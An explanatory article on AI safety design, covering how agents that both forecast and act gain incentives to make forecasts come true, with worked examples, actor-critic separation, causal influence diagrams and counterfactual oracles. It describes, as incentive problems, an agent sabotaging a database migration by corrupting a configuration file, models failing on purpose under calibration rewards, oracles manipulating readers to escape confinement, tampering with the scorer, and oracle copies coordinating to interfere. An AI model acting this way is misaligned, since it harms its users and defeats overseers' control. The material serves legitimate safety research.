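# Separating forecasting from acting in AI agent systems

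## Why a forecaster that can act may change what it forecasts

Separating forecasting from acting is an approach to designing AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor, a web browser or a payment account. Agents constantly need to forecast things like whether a plan will work, whether new code will pass its tests, or whether a customer will accept an offer. In the simplest design, one model both states how likely a result is and does the work that decides the result. That model can improve its forecasting record by learning more about the world, but also by acting to make its forecasts come true. The approach tries to allow only the first, either by giving forecasting and acting to different components or by scoring them on different things.

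A *forecast* here is a probability for an *outcome*, something that will turn out either to have happened or not. The *forecaster* is the component that states the probability, and the *actor* is the component that chooses and carries out actions; one model may fill both roles. An *episode* is one run of the system, from receiving the task until the result is known. An *end-state score* is computed from the state of the world, or of the task environment, at the end of an episode, such as whether the tests pass or whether the money is in the account. A *training signal* is any quantity used to change a model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) or to choose which version of the model to keep. An end-state score becomes a training signal when developers use it for either purpose.

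### What the Brier score rewards

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the standard definition: a rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier score the algebra is short. A forecaster who believes that the event has probability p, and who reports q, expects to lose

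p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero when the forecaster is honest. The term p(1 − p) is the penalty due to the event's uncertainty: 0.25 for a fair coin, 0.24 at p = 0.6, 0.09 at p = 0.9, and zero when the event is certain or impossible. The usual argument for honest reporting takes p as given, an assumption that Oesterheld and colleagues set out to relax. A forecaster that can influence p can also reduce p(1 − p), by pushing p towards 0 or 1. Switching to another proper scoring rule would not help, because every strictly proper rule gives a better expected score when the distribution of outcomes is more extreme (Hudson, 2025, *Joint Scoring Rules*).

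A forecaster can influence the outcome through its own actions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a proposal from an AI safety organisation, gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who must predict how Brazil will do. He can predict a defeat and then throw the game. Something similar happens on prediction markets, where people bet on events. WPSU's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets and the midterms* (2026) reports that market operators caught George Santos, who once sat in Congress, placing a bet that he would not attend the State of the Union speech.

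A forecast can also change the outcome through people who read it and act on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term *performative* for a prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default even more likely. A forecast can also make the predicted outcome less likely, as when drivers avoid a road because of a forecast of heavy traffic.

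### A worked example: the software migration

Suppose an agent has to move a company's software from an old database to a new one, and must forecast beforehand whether it will finish. The forecast is scored by squared error, and the agent correctly believes that its probability of success is 0.6. If it reports 0.6 and does its best, its loss is 0.16 if it succeeds and 0.36 if it fails, so its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. It can instead reduce its loss to 0 by forecasting 0 and making sure that the migration fails, for example by corrupting a configuration file.

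Any sensible developer would also reward the agent for finishing. Suppose finishing earns B points and the forecasting loss has weight w. The honest attempt then scores 0.6B − 0.24w on average and sabotage scores 0, so sabotage scores higher when w is above 2.5B.

The same calculation works for any probability of success p. Honest effort is worth pB − wp(1 − p), so sabotage is worth more when w(1 − p) exceeds B. Hard tasks are therefore the most exposed to sabotage. At p = 0.1, the weight w only has to exceed about 1.1B. If w is no larger than B, sabotage is never worth more than honest effort.

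Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proved this last point for language models that answer a question and state their confidence. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss. A model maximizes it by giving the answer most likely to be correct, along with an honest probability. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages, a model trained this way answered 62.1% correctly, compared with 63.0% for one trained on correctness alone. Its calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate) was 0.03, compared with 0.37. The proof does not extend to the logarithmic score, another common proper scoring rule, because its losses have no upper limit and can outweigh any reward for a correct answer.

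Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained small language models under a range of such rewards, including some above the safe weight. With the Brier score as the only reward, a model of three billion parameters ended with accuracy near zero on all four of their question sets. With a correctness reward and twice the safe weight (w = 2B), failing on purpose earns more reward than trying whenever p is below one half. On a version of HotpotQA with some source passages removed, this reward gave 53% accuracy on easy questions, compared with 63% after training on correctness alone. Accuracy was 23% rather than 43% on medium questions, and 10% rather than 21% on hard ones. On one set of mathematics problems, the model almost stopped giving right answers. Late in training, some of its replies were "Unknown",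 with confidence 0.

The same weight did almost no damage on another mathematics set, BigMath, even on hard questions that the model got right only about a third of the time. So an incentive to fail does not guarantee that training will teach a model to fail. These models were also small and could exert influence only by answering badly, whereas an agent with access to a company's servers has many more means of influence.

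### Why one score cannot serve both jobs

Some developers keep w small. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a paper on tool-using agents, tries a weight of one third on the Brier term because, at equal weights, the worst reward for a correct attempt is no higher than the best reward for an incorrect one. A small weight removes the motive for failing on purpose when the forecast is about the same success that earns B, but it may not when the forecast is about something else.

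It does much less in other cases. If the agent also forecasts whether the migration will take more than ten hours, and its task reward doesn't depend on the duration, then B is zero for that forecast and any positive weight rewards the agent for changing the duration to match its forecast. Partial credit can also distort the agent's choice of task. Suppose the full migration is worth 1 point and succeeds with probability 0.6, while a cut-down version is worth half a point and is certain to succeed. Without a forecasting penalty, the full version has the higher expected score, 0.6 against 0.5. Subtracting the Brier loss with a weight of 1 lowers the full version's score to 0.36 and leaves the cut-down version's at 0.5, so the agent does the less valuable job because its result is easier to forecast. Tan and colleagues consider only answers that are wholly right or wholly wrong, and leave partial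 credit to future work.

An actor should earn credit for causing good end states, but a forecaster should earn credit only for a forecast that matches the end state. If an agent forecasts 0 and the migration then fails, its score is the same whether it foresaw the failure or arranged it. Training the whole system on that score necessarily rewards both honest forecasting and arranging outcomes. Lowering w shrinks both rewards by the same factor.

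### When only the readers can act

Taking away the agent's tools does not fully solve the problem. If the company's own engineers do the migration and the AI system only publishes a forecast, a hopeful forecast still encourages them and a gloomy one makes them give up early. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models this effect by moving the true probability some fraction of the way towards the forecast. If the probability starts at 0.6, an honest forecast leaves it unchanged and is therefore accurate, but does not get the best expected score. When the probability moves a quarter of the way, forecasting 0.65 gives the lowest expected Brier loss, although the true probability is then about 0.61. When it moves halfway, the best forecast is 1, although the true probability is then 0.8. Chan proves that under this model no strictly proper rule makes honesty optimal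 unless the initial probability is exactly 0, one half or 1. Auditing forecasters and fining them for misreports narrows the gap, but Chan doubts that anyone knows how to impose a fine on an algorithm.

The worry is much older than machine learning. According to the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that an authoritative economic forecast must invalidate itself by changing what people do. Other scholars replied that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, then some forecast must equal the outcome it causes. That is true, but such a forecast does not necessarily score best. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it best fits the data that its own use produces, and *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss once its effects are included. In their simplest example, a biased coin, the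 stable and optimal models coincide only when the forecast has no influence.

In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the response curve they assume, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent, meaning that each matches the probability of a run once readers have seen it. But a forecast of 100% has the lowest expected Brier loss. It raises the real probability to 94.6% and has an expected loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10%. An AI that chose its forecasts purely by expected score would therefore announce a certain run on a bank that would probably have survived the honest forecast.

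Hudson's hospital example has no self-consistent forecast. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient dies 90% of the time without that care and 20% of the time with it. Any forecast above 70% therefore lowers the risk to 20%, while any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which is just low enough to withhold the care. One response is to forecast separately for each possible treatment, but that has incentive problems of its own. Even where accurate forecasts are possible, accuracy is not a sufficient goal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that social events can always be predicted accurately in a certain statistical sense, whatever influence the predictions have, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

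### How the incentive arises without anyone designing it

A forecaster can become manipulative even if its developer doesn't want this and the forecaster has no plan. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) discuss comparable problems on human forecasting platforms in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. They observe that different forecasts of an Ebola outbreak may provoke different responses, and so lead to different numbers of deaths. They also distinguish several ways in which a flawed scoring system can shape behaviour: forecasters may exploit it consciously, those who happen to behave as it rewards may rise to the top of the rankings, or forecasters may treat their scores as feedback and learn the rewarded behaviour without noticing.

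Ordinary supervised training on past records does not directly push a model towards manipulation, because each update moves the forecast towards the recorded outcome and cannot change that outcome. Hudson notes that in the hospital example, this kind of training would leave the forecast fluctuating around 70% without settling there. He lists several ways the incentive to manipulate can return. A system may search over possible answers and give the one with the best estimated score. If the estimate includes an answer's effects on its readers, the search will find answers that score well because of those effects. Developers may build in this search, or the model may learn to do it. Developers or the market can also favour models whose forecasts happen to steer events. Finally, a future training method that does not rely on gradients (the small corrective updates described above) might lack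 their protection against manipulation.

Generalization from historical data is harder to rule out. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein discuss it in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, where an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Historical data contains no cases in which the oracle's own forecast affected the outcome, so two different policies have the same training loss. A *consequence-blind* oracle forecasts as if its answer had no effects, while a *consequence-aware* oracle gives whichever answer will score best once its effects have played out. The two behave differently only in use, when people start to act on the answers. Hudson and Treutlein consider an oracle that is blind to all its effects ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no way to structure training to make it more likely.

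Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) are more hopeful in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They argue that prediction is such a simple objective that models may be easier to align with it than with any other objective they know of. But a pure predictor, as they describe it, must choose each output because it is the best prediction available at that point, never because it will make later predictions easier. Whether training on past data produces such a model is an empirical question about how models generalize, and low loss on that data does not settle it.

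## What must be kept apart: weights, scores, information and gradients

Developers decide how to build and train a forecaster, though they cannot easily control how it generalizes. They can give forecasting and acting different weights, different scores or different information, and they can block gradients between the two. A system can have any of these kinds of separation without the others, so calling its forecaster "separate" is ambiguous without specifying which kind.

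### Actors, critics and stop-gradients

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for the results of its actions, and many of its methods already split acting from forecasting. In an *actor-critic* method, the actor gives each possible action a probability, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current state. After each step, training computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

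where V(s) is the critic's estimate before the step, r is the reward from the step, V(s′) is the estimate afterwards, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that discounts later rewards. A positive δ means that the step went better than the critic forecast, and training then makes that action more likely. Suppose the migration agent's critic expects a reward of 0.6, and raises this to 0.8 once a large table has copied correctly. That step gets a δ of about 0.2. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls the critic "a learned measuring instrument" rather than a second agent. Its own training reduces the squared gap between its estimates and the rewards that follow, so it is a forecaster of reward.

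The actor and critic may be two networks or one. In a single network, shared layers called the *trunk* process the input, and two small output layers called *heads* produce the action and the estimate. Language-model developers often attach the critic as an extra head on the model they are training. Training then minimizes a weighted sum of the actor's and critic's losses.

A *stop-gradient* limits what such training can change. Training works out how to adjust each weight by starting from the loss and going backwards through the calculations that produced it. A stop-gradient makes this backward pass treat one number as a constant. The forward calculation still uses the number, but the weights that produced it are not adjusted through it. Actor-critic programs usually put a stop-gradient on δ in the actor's loss, so that training cannot lower that loss by distorting the critic's estimates.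 But if the actor and critic share a trunk, the critic's loss can still change the features that the actor depends on, as it does in Bista's sample program.

### Four kinds of separation

For a forecaster and an actor, the definitions are:

- *Different weights*: no weight belongs to both components, although one may receive the other's output.
- *Different scores*: the forecaster's accuracy does not train or select the actor, and the actor's success does not train or select the forecaster.
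- *Restricted information*: the network's wiring, or the scaffold (the ordinary program code that calls models and passes text between them), withholds something from one component, such as the forecast from the actor or the goal from the forecaster.
- *Blocked gradients*: the backward pass from one component's loss never changes the other's weights.

In an experiment with simulated drones, the actor and critic share information but not gradients. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, trained a small drone to catch another. The actor receives only a coarse camera image and its own previous action, and keeps a running memory of what it has seen. The critic receives that memory and the true positions of both drones. A stop-gradient keeps the critic's errors from changing the memory.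 Louette and colleagues prove that the true state and the memory together are enough to forecast reward, because past observations can affect the actor's future choices only through its memory. Their critic reached about the same final reward as one with its own memory network, and learned faster.

The stop-gradient lets information pass from the actor to the critic but blocks gradients from flowing back. Without it, the weights would still be separate, but the critic's errors would alter the actor's memory, which is known to make this kind of training unstable.

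Information can also be restricted inside a single network. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes one transformer that both predicts video and chooses actions. The part that chooses actions can use everything in the network, but the part that predicts video cannot use the part that contains the task. Its predictions can therefore depend on the actions taken but not directly on the goal. Without this restriction, a model might predict an open drawer because the task is to open it, whatever the robot's arm does. *WorldAgen* (2026) similarly hides the task from a robot system's predictor, while training the predictor and actor together.

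An actor can still make forecasts even if it shares no weights with the forecaster. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) uses two independent networks because forecasting reward requires problem-specific details that would make an actor overfit. Its actor network still has an extra head that estimates how much better each action is than average. Conversely, a model that is no longer being trained can forecast under one prompt and act under another. The two roles then share all their weights, but no gradient passes between them.

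Different weights do not guarantee different scores either. Suppose one model forecasts a probability q that the migration will succeed, and another model carries it out. The second model's reward is B for finishing, minus w times the forecast's Brier loss. It gets B − w(1 − q)² if it finishes and −wq² if it fails, so failing gives a higher reward whenever w(1 − 2q) exceeds B. If w is 2B, for example, a forecast of 0.2 is low enough for the model to do better by failing.

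### Influence diagrams and the incentive to control

Drawing the system as a *causal influence diagram* helps show what each kind of separation achieves. The diagram is a set of points joined by arrows, with no loops. Each point is a decision, a fact about the world, or a score that the decision-maker maximizes. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision means that the decision-maker has that information when choosing.

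Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*. Imagine that a decision-maker could change its decision only as far as the decision affects some variable X, with everything else left as it was. If this could change the expected score under every optimal policy, there is an incentive to control X. They prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path

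decision → X → score.

An incentive requires a path, but whether a path creates an incentive, and how strong that incentive is, depends on the numbers. For example, an agent with w below B still has a path from its work through the outcome to its forecasting score, but it never gains from sabotage.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and is scored on clicks. The posts affect the reader's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system has an incentive to change opinions. They propose scoring it instead on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the reader's original opinions. The posts may still change what the reader thinks, but this no longer affects the score.

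Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, found a gap in this argument. Developers commonly build a click model from records of how people responded to past recommendations. The model then includes the effects of influence, and a recommender trained on it will adapt to how posts change opinions. Everitt and colleagues warn that the predicted clicks must be those of the original, uninfluenced reader, but the diagram looks the same whether or not they are. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path criterion is reliable only if the rules behind the facts and scores do not depend on other rules in the system. They therefore add a second point to the diagram for each variable, to represent the rule that determines it.

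### The migration agent, before and after separation

In the single-agent version, one decision covers both the forecast and the work:

forecast and work → outcome → score

forecast and work → score

The second line is there because the forecast enters the Brier loss directly. The path through the outcome allows an incentive to finish the migration, which the developers want, but also an unwanted incentive to make the outcome match the forecast.

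For a separated pair, the diagram has two decisions and two scores:

work → outcome → task reward

forecast → accuracy score ← outcome

The actor can affect the forecaster's accuracy score by influencing the outcome, but the actor isn't scored on accuracy. The forecaster can't influence the outcome, so it can improve its score only by forecasting better.

Different scores are what remove the arrow from the forecast to the actor's score. Restricted information removes a different arrow, from the forecast to the work. If the scaffold shows the forecast to the actor, the diagram gains the path

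forecast → work → outcome → accuracy score,

and the forecaster has a possible incentive to change the outcome. (The path criterion applies to the forecaster here if the actor's way of responding stays fixed, so that the actor is simply part of the forecaster's environment.)

Using different weights or blocking gradients changes the diagram of training, where arrows run from scores to weights and from weights to decisions, but removes nothing from the diagram of a single episode. With shared weights, one node feeds both the forecast and the work, and using different weights splits that node in two. Blocking gradients removes only the gradient-based part of the arrow from the accuracy score to the actor's weights. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers learners that respond only to immediate reward, and so cannot learn from the later effects of their actions.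 If developers train many such learners in parallel and repeatedly copy the best performers, the selection responds to those later effects. The definition of different scores therefore covers selection as well as training.

### Two harmless parts can steer together

Checking each component alone can miss an incentive that the system as a whole has. Kenton and colleagues analyse an actor-critic system that makes a single choice. The actor's score is the critic's estimate for the action it chooses, and the critic's score depends on how close that estimate is to the actual reward. Neither component has a path from its decision through the state of the world to its own score, so the path criterion finds no incentive for either one to influence the state.

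Yet the actor and critic together do steer the state. Suppose a good state gives reward with probability 0.9 and a bad state with probability 0.2. Action 1 leads to the good state 80% of the time, and action 0 leads to it 30% of the time. An accurate critic gives action 1 a value of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 and action 0 a value of 0.41, so the actor chooses action 1. If the two actions swapped effects, a retrained critic would swap its estimates and the actor would choose action 0. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves that the pair behaves exactly like one agent that maximizes the reward directly.

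Actor-critic systems are designed to do this, and it is harmless if the reward covers only the task. But developers must also check what the whole system maximizes. If the reward that the critic estimates includes the accuracy of some forecast, the actor and critic together will steer towards accurate forecasts, even though the actor's score doesn't include accuracy.

### Hard cases

The table applies the definitions to five designs. The last column, which matters most, shows whether any component gains from making a forecast come true.

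| Design | Different weights | Different scores | Restricted information | Blocked gradients | Gain from making a forecast come true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic network with a common trunk | Heads only | Yes | No | No | None directly, but forecasting errors alter the actor's features |
| One model under two prompts | No | Depends on training | Possible | Only without further training | Yes, if training rewards the acting role for accuracy |
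| Two models paid from one reward | Yes | No | Possible | Yes | Yes, if the reward includes accuracy |
| One model with two losses and a stop-gradient | Heads only | Yes | No | In one direction | None, unless developers select versions by accuracy |
| Frozen forecaster read by a planner | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None, but forecasts still affect outcomes |

In the common-trunk network, the critic's loss changes the actor's behaviour through the shared trunk, which it can pull towards features that suit forecasting better than acting. The loss does not reward the actor for making outcomes predictable. As in training on past records, the update cannot change the recorded reward, so an action gets no credit for having made that reward easier to forecast. Subtracting the critic's squared error from the actor's reward would give the action that credit. The effect of a forecasting error on the actor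 therefore depends on whether it enters training as a loss on the forecast or as part of the reward for acting.

A stop-gradient at the point where the forecasting head reads the trunk lets the head learn from the actor's features without changing them. Further training of the actor, however, still changes the features that the forecasts depend on.

Using separate models for forecasting and acting does not by itself remove the incentive to make forecasts come true, because both models can be rewarded more when one does, even if they share no weights. A single model can fill both roles without that incentive if its forecasts are trained only on recorded outcomes, its actions are trained only on the task reward, and nobody selects versions by how accurately they forecast tasks they carried out themselves. The shared weights may still carry habits from one role into the other, but that would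 come from how the model generalizes, since the scores do not reward it.

A shared reward does not necessarily turn two models into one agent. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two components each choose 0 or 1. Both receive a score of 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and 0 otherwise. If both start at 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there, whereas a single agent would choose 1 for both. Each component can still affect the shared score through the outcome, which is enough for a control incentive.

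### A separate forecaster still has influence

A frozen forecaster, whose weights no longer change, has no score to improve. Kenton and colleagues compare such systems to a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat works as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count a training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. By the same reasoning, freezing a forecaster removes the incentive only as long as developers don't choose its successor by how accurate its published forecasts were.

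Forecasts still influence actions. If a planner takes whichever action is forecast to have the best outcome, any error in the forecasts can cause an error in its actions. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that predicts what cameras will show. The planner may choose an action that makes people look happy on camera rather than one that makes them happy.

Human readers have the same effect. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a simplified epidemic in which officials impose social distancing, and so prevent an outbreak, only if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. As in Hudson's hospital example, no forecast can be correct, and the best-scoring one is just too low to trigger the protective response. Even if the forecaster had its own weights,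 its own score and no tools, and received no gradient from the officials' decisions, its forecast would still affect its accuracy score through their decision and the outbreak. To remove that path while people still use the forecasts, developers have to change which forecasts they score or what they ask the forecaster to predict.

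## Counterfactual oracles: scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

Scoring a forecast that nobody reads rewards only accuracy, because the forecast cannot influence anyone, but nobody can use it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a *counterfactual oracle* as a compromise. It answers every question, but a random draw hides a small share of its answers, and only the hidden answers earn a score. People read the rest. The oracle therefore scores best by answering every question as if nobody would read the answer.

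### From question to reward

Armstrong and O'Rourke start from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and maximizes its reward. It can affect the world only through its answers, but at least one answer would get people to release it from confinement, which would bring it the maximum reward. An ordinary oracle would therefore give that answer. Shutting the oracle down before anyone reads its answer would remove its motive to manipulate people, but also any reason to be accurate.

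The random draw restores that reason. A single episode goes as follows:

1. Users ask about a measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle answers with a number o.
2. A random device decides whether an *erasure event* E occurs. The probability is small, perhaps 1%.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the scaffold shuts it down. People read the answer only after the shutdown.
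4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic scorer stores it, waits for the true value of F, and pays the oracle S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.

The reward in both cases is R = I_E · S(F, o), where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle gets no reward for persuading a reader to release it, because people read answers only in episodes whose reward is already fixed at zero.

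*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) calls the two cases *read mode* and *reward mode*. In read mode the answer can affect the outcome but the outcome cannot affect the reward, while in reward mode the outcome can affect the reward but the answer cannot affect the outcome. Each mode removes a different link in the causal path from answer to outcome to reward, so the oracle never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the outcome at the same time. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar et al., 2019) represents the same idea as two copies of the world, with a reward that depends only on the copy in which nobody reads the answer.

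### Why the best answer is the expected value after erasure

Write 𝔼 for an expected value and ε for the probability of erasure. If the answer has no effect on ε, the expected reward is

𝔼[R] = ε · 𝔼[S(F, o) | E].

The factor ε multiplies every answer's score equally, so it makes no difference to which answer is best. With squared error as the score, S(F, o) = −(F − o)², and writing m for 𝔼[F | E], the expected value of F given an erasure,

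𝔼[S(F, o) | E] = −(o − m)² − Var(F | E).

Nobody reads o after an erasure, so neither m nor the variance depends on o. The oracle can improve its score only by bringing o closer to m, so its best answer is o = m. The variance corresponds to p(1 − p) in the Brier score, but a counterfactual oracle cannot reduce it.

The argument works for any proper scoring rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke build their rule from a strictly convex function g, as S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). Taking g(o) = o² gives F² minus the squared error, and the oracle cannot influence F². Users can also use this construction to ask which value of a variable is most likely, and how likely it is. If the oracle reports its true probability o for a value, its expected score is g(o), so when g is increasing, it does best by naming the most likely value. Users can also ask several questions in one episode and add up the scores.

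### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies given only each company's identity. When nobody reads the forecast, the companies earn fixed profits ranging from 0 to 25. When the forecast is public, investors and customers respond to it, and a company's profit becomes 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network learns only from "erased" episodes, in which nobody reads the forecast.

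For the company that earns 6 if nobody reads the forecast, the best counterfactual answer is 6. Publishing that forecast raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so readers get a forecast that is 1.8 too low. A self-confirming forecast x must satisfy x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives x = 10.5.

In the experiment, the squared error fell to zero on erased episodes but stayed positive on published ones. Under the rule, a perfect counterfactual forecast misses the published profit by 30% of the unread profit, so the mean squared error on published episodes levels off at about 19 if every company comes up equally often.

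A network trained on published results would have moved towards a forecast of 10.5 without planning anything. A forecast of 6 would have led to a profit of 7.8, a forecast of 7.8 to a profit of 8.88, and so on. At 10.5, its forecasts would be exactly right, and the company would be earning 75% more than it would have without them. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate for readers who just want to know the profit, but its reward never favours one published outcome over another. The experiment doesn't show whether the design would restrain a system capable of manipulation, since this network couldn't model its readers.

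### A version for sequence predictors

Armstrong later showed that the design does not need a reward. A sequence predictor, such as a language model, learns to continue a record of past events. In his version, the record alternates between the system's predictions and the observations that followed, and a symbol e marks each prediction that nobody saw. To make a new prediction, the system assumes that an e comes next in the record and predicts the observation after it. The method requires that after an e, the next observation has the same probabilities whatever the prediction was.

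Comparing outcomes when the forecast is published with outcomes when nobody reads it gives a rough measure of how much publication matters. If the oracle has been forecasting profits of 6 for the company above, its record shows actual profits of 6 when the forecast went unread and 7.8 when it was published. The gap of 1.8 is the effect of publication, and a large gap suggests that the oracle could use its forecasts to manipulate events substantially.

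### Learning from one episode in a hundred

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restates the design in ordinary machine learning terms. The system keeps learning while in use, but only from randomly selected episodes in which nobody sees its output until the true answer has been recorded. Episodes with published output produce no update. This avoids a problem with giving them a reward of zero, which might change a learning algorithm's estimates of which answers are good.

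Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* argues for selecting training cases at random. The draw comes after the system has answered, so any case might turn out to be a training case. If the system can't predict the draw, its training cases can't differ noticeably from the cases in which people rely on it. Historical records don't ensure this. Hudson and Treutlein point out that an erased episode concerns a forecast that would normally have influenced events, and no historical record does. But a system that can predict the draw could forecast accurately in the erased episodes and do something else in the rest.

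Training data accumulates slowly under this scheme. With an erasure rate of 1%, a thousand training cases require about 100,000 questions, and a forecast about next year takes a year to score. Some of the erased forecasts may also have been badly needed. Suppose the doctors in Hudson's hospital example give extra care only after reading a forecast of high risk. If a thousand patients each have a 90% risk of death without that care and a 20% risk with it, a 1% erasure rate means that about ten miss the extra care, and about nine of them die instead of two. The hospital could restrict erasures to low-stakes cases, but the oracle would then never learn from the high-stakes ones.

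*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which people can read every real answer, because the erasure happens only inside the world model that the oracle uses to choose its answer. The oracle then depends on that model being right about what happens when nobody reads an answer, and it has no real erased episodes to correct the model's mistakes.

### A second oracle

People who lose an answer they wanted will be tempted to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the second answer can change the outcome used to score the first. Suppose the managers of the company that earns 6 always consult a backup oracle when the main oracle's answer is erased. The backup's best answer is 6, the profit when nobody reads either forecast. But the main oracle is scored when investors have read the backup's 6,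 which raises the profit to 7.8, so the main oracle forecasts 7.8. Adding a third oracle behind the backup raises the main oracle's forecast to 8.88, and a long enough chain brings it close to 10.5.

The ban is hard to enforce. Hudson and Treutlein expect operators to ask again in different words, or to ask related questions whose answers reveal the hidden answer. They also describe a hypothetical case in which nobody asks twice. OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as if nobody will see its own answer but people will see the other oracle's.

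In the profit example, assume that investors respond to either oracle's forecast in the same way. When a draw hides one oracle's answer, they still read the other's, so each oracle scores best by forecasting 4.2 plus 60% of its rival's forecast. The only stable outcome is for both to forecast 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that each was meant to avoid. If independent draws hide each answer 1% of the time, both oracles still settle at about 10.4.

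All the oracles could share one random draw, a remedy raised in the discussion under the post on random training episodes. An erasure would then hide every forecast at once, and each oracle would learn to answer 6. But everyone who runs an influential forecaster would have to cooperate, and competing firms may not want to.

The oracle could instead predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist. Hudson and Treutlein observe that people in such a world would have strong reason to build a replacement and ask it the same question. Ruling out all oracles solves that problem, but no random draw can produce a world without oracles to train on, and forecasts about such a world may be of little use. They might contain good AI safety research, for example, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI. A milder option is to imagine that the oracle is replaced with a simple oracle that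 gives fixed probabilities. The real oracle then predicts what would happen if people read the simple oracle's answer. This gives a single well-defined forecast, provided that the real oracle can't influence the choice of replacement.

### Influencing the draw or the scorer

The derivation assumed that the answer does not affect the chance of erasure. If it does, the oracle maximizes P(E | o) · 𝔼[S(F, o) | E, o], and may gain by giving a less accurate answer that changes P(E | o). Suppose the migration from the earlier example succeeds with probability 0.6 when nobody reads the forecast, and the score is minus the Brier loss. An honest answer has an expected loss of 0.24 in an erased episode. If some other answer could reduce the chance of erasure from 1% to 0.5%, the oracle would score higher overall by giving it, even if its forecast were as low as 0.12. With a score that is always positive,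 the oracle would gain by making erasure more likely. The obvious protection is to decide erasure with a physical random source that the oracle cannot observe or influence. The operators must also follow the draw, because if they tended to spare important answers from erasure, P(E) would depend on what the answer says.

The scorer needs the same protection. Alex Turner, commenting on the same post, objects that a physical machine computes the loss and a capable oracle could tamper with it, so the designers still have to confine a system that is trying to escape. The reply is that this machine can be very simple, which makes it much harder to manipulate than a human reader. It stores the oracle's answer in protected memory, receives the true value from a source that has had no access to the answer, and computes the distance between them.

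But a simple scorer doesn't determine what the oracle learns to minimize. One model might minimize the real distance between answer and outcome, while another minimizes whatever number the scorer produces. The two behave identically until one finds a way to tamper. Even a model that minimizes the real distance could do so by changing the outcome, if it escaped its confinement. As with training on past records, gradient updates don't directly reward either kind of tampering, but a model may still generalize to it.

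### Oracles that reason about their copies

Shutting the oracle down before anyone reads its answer removes the motive to manipulate only if the oracle is indifferent to everything outside the current episode. But many copies of the oracle may be running at once, and copies facing similar questions will probably reason the same way. A copy can't raise its own score by manipulating its readers, because it is scored only when nobody reads its answer. While it waits for its score, however, another copy's answer might persuade people to interfere with the scorer. Every copy would then gain if they all sent such messages, even though none gains from its own.

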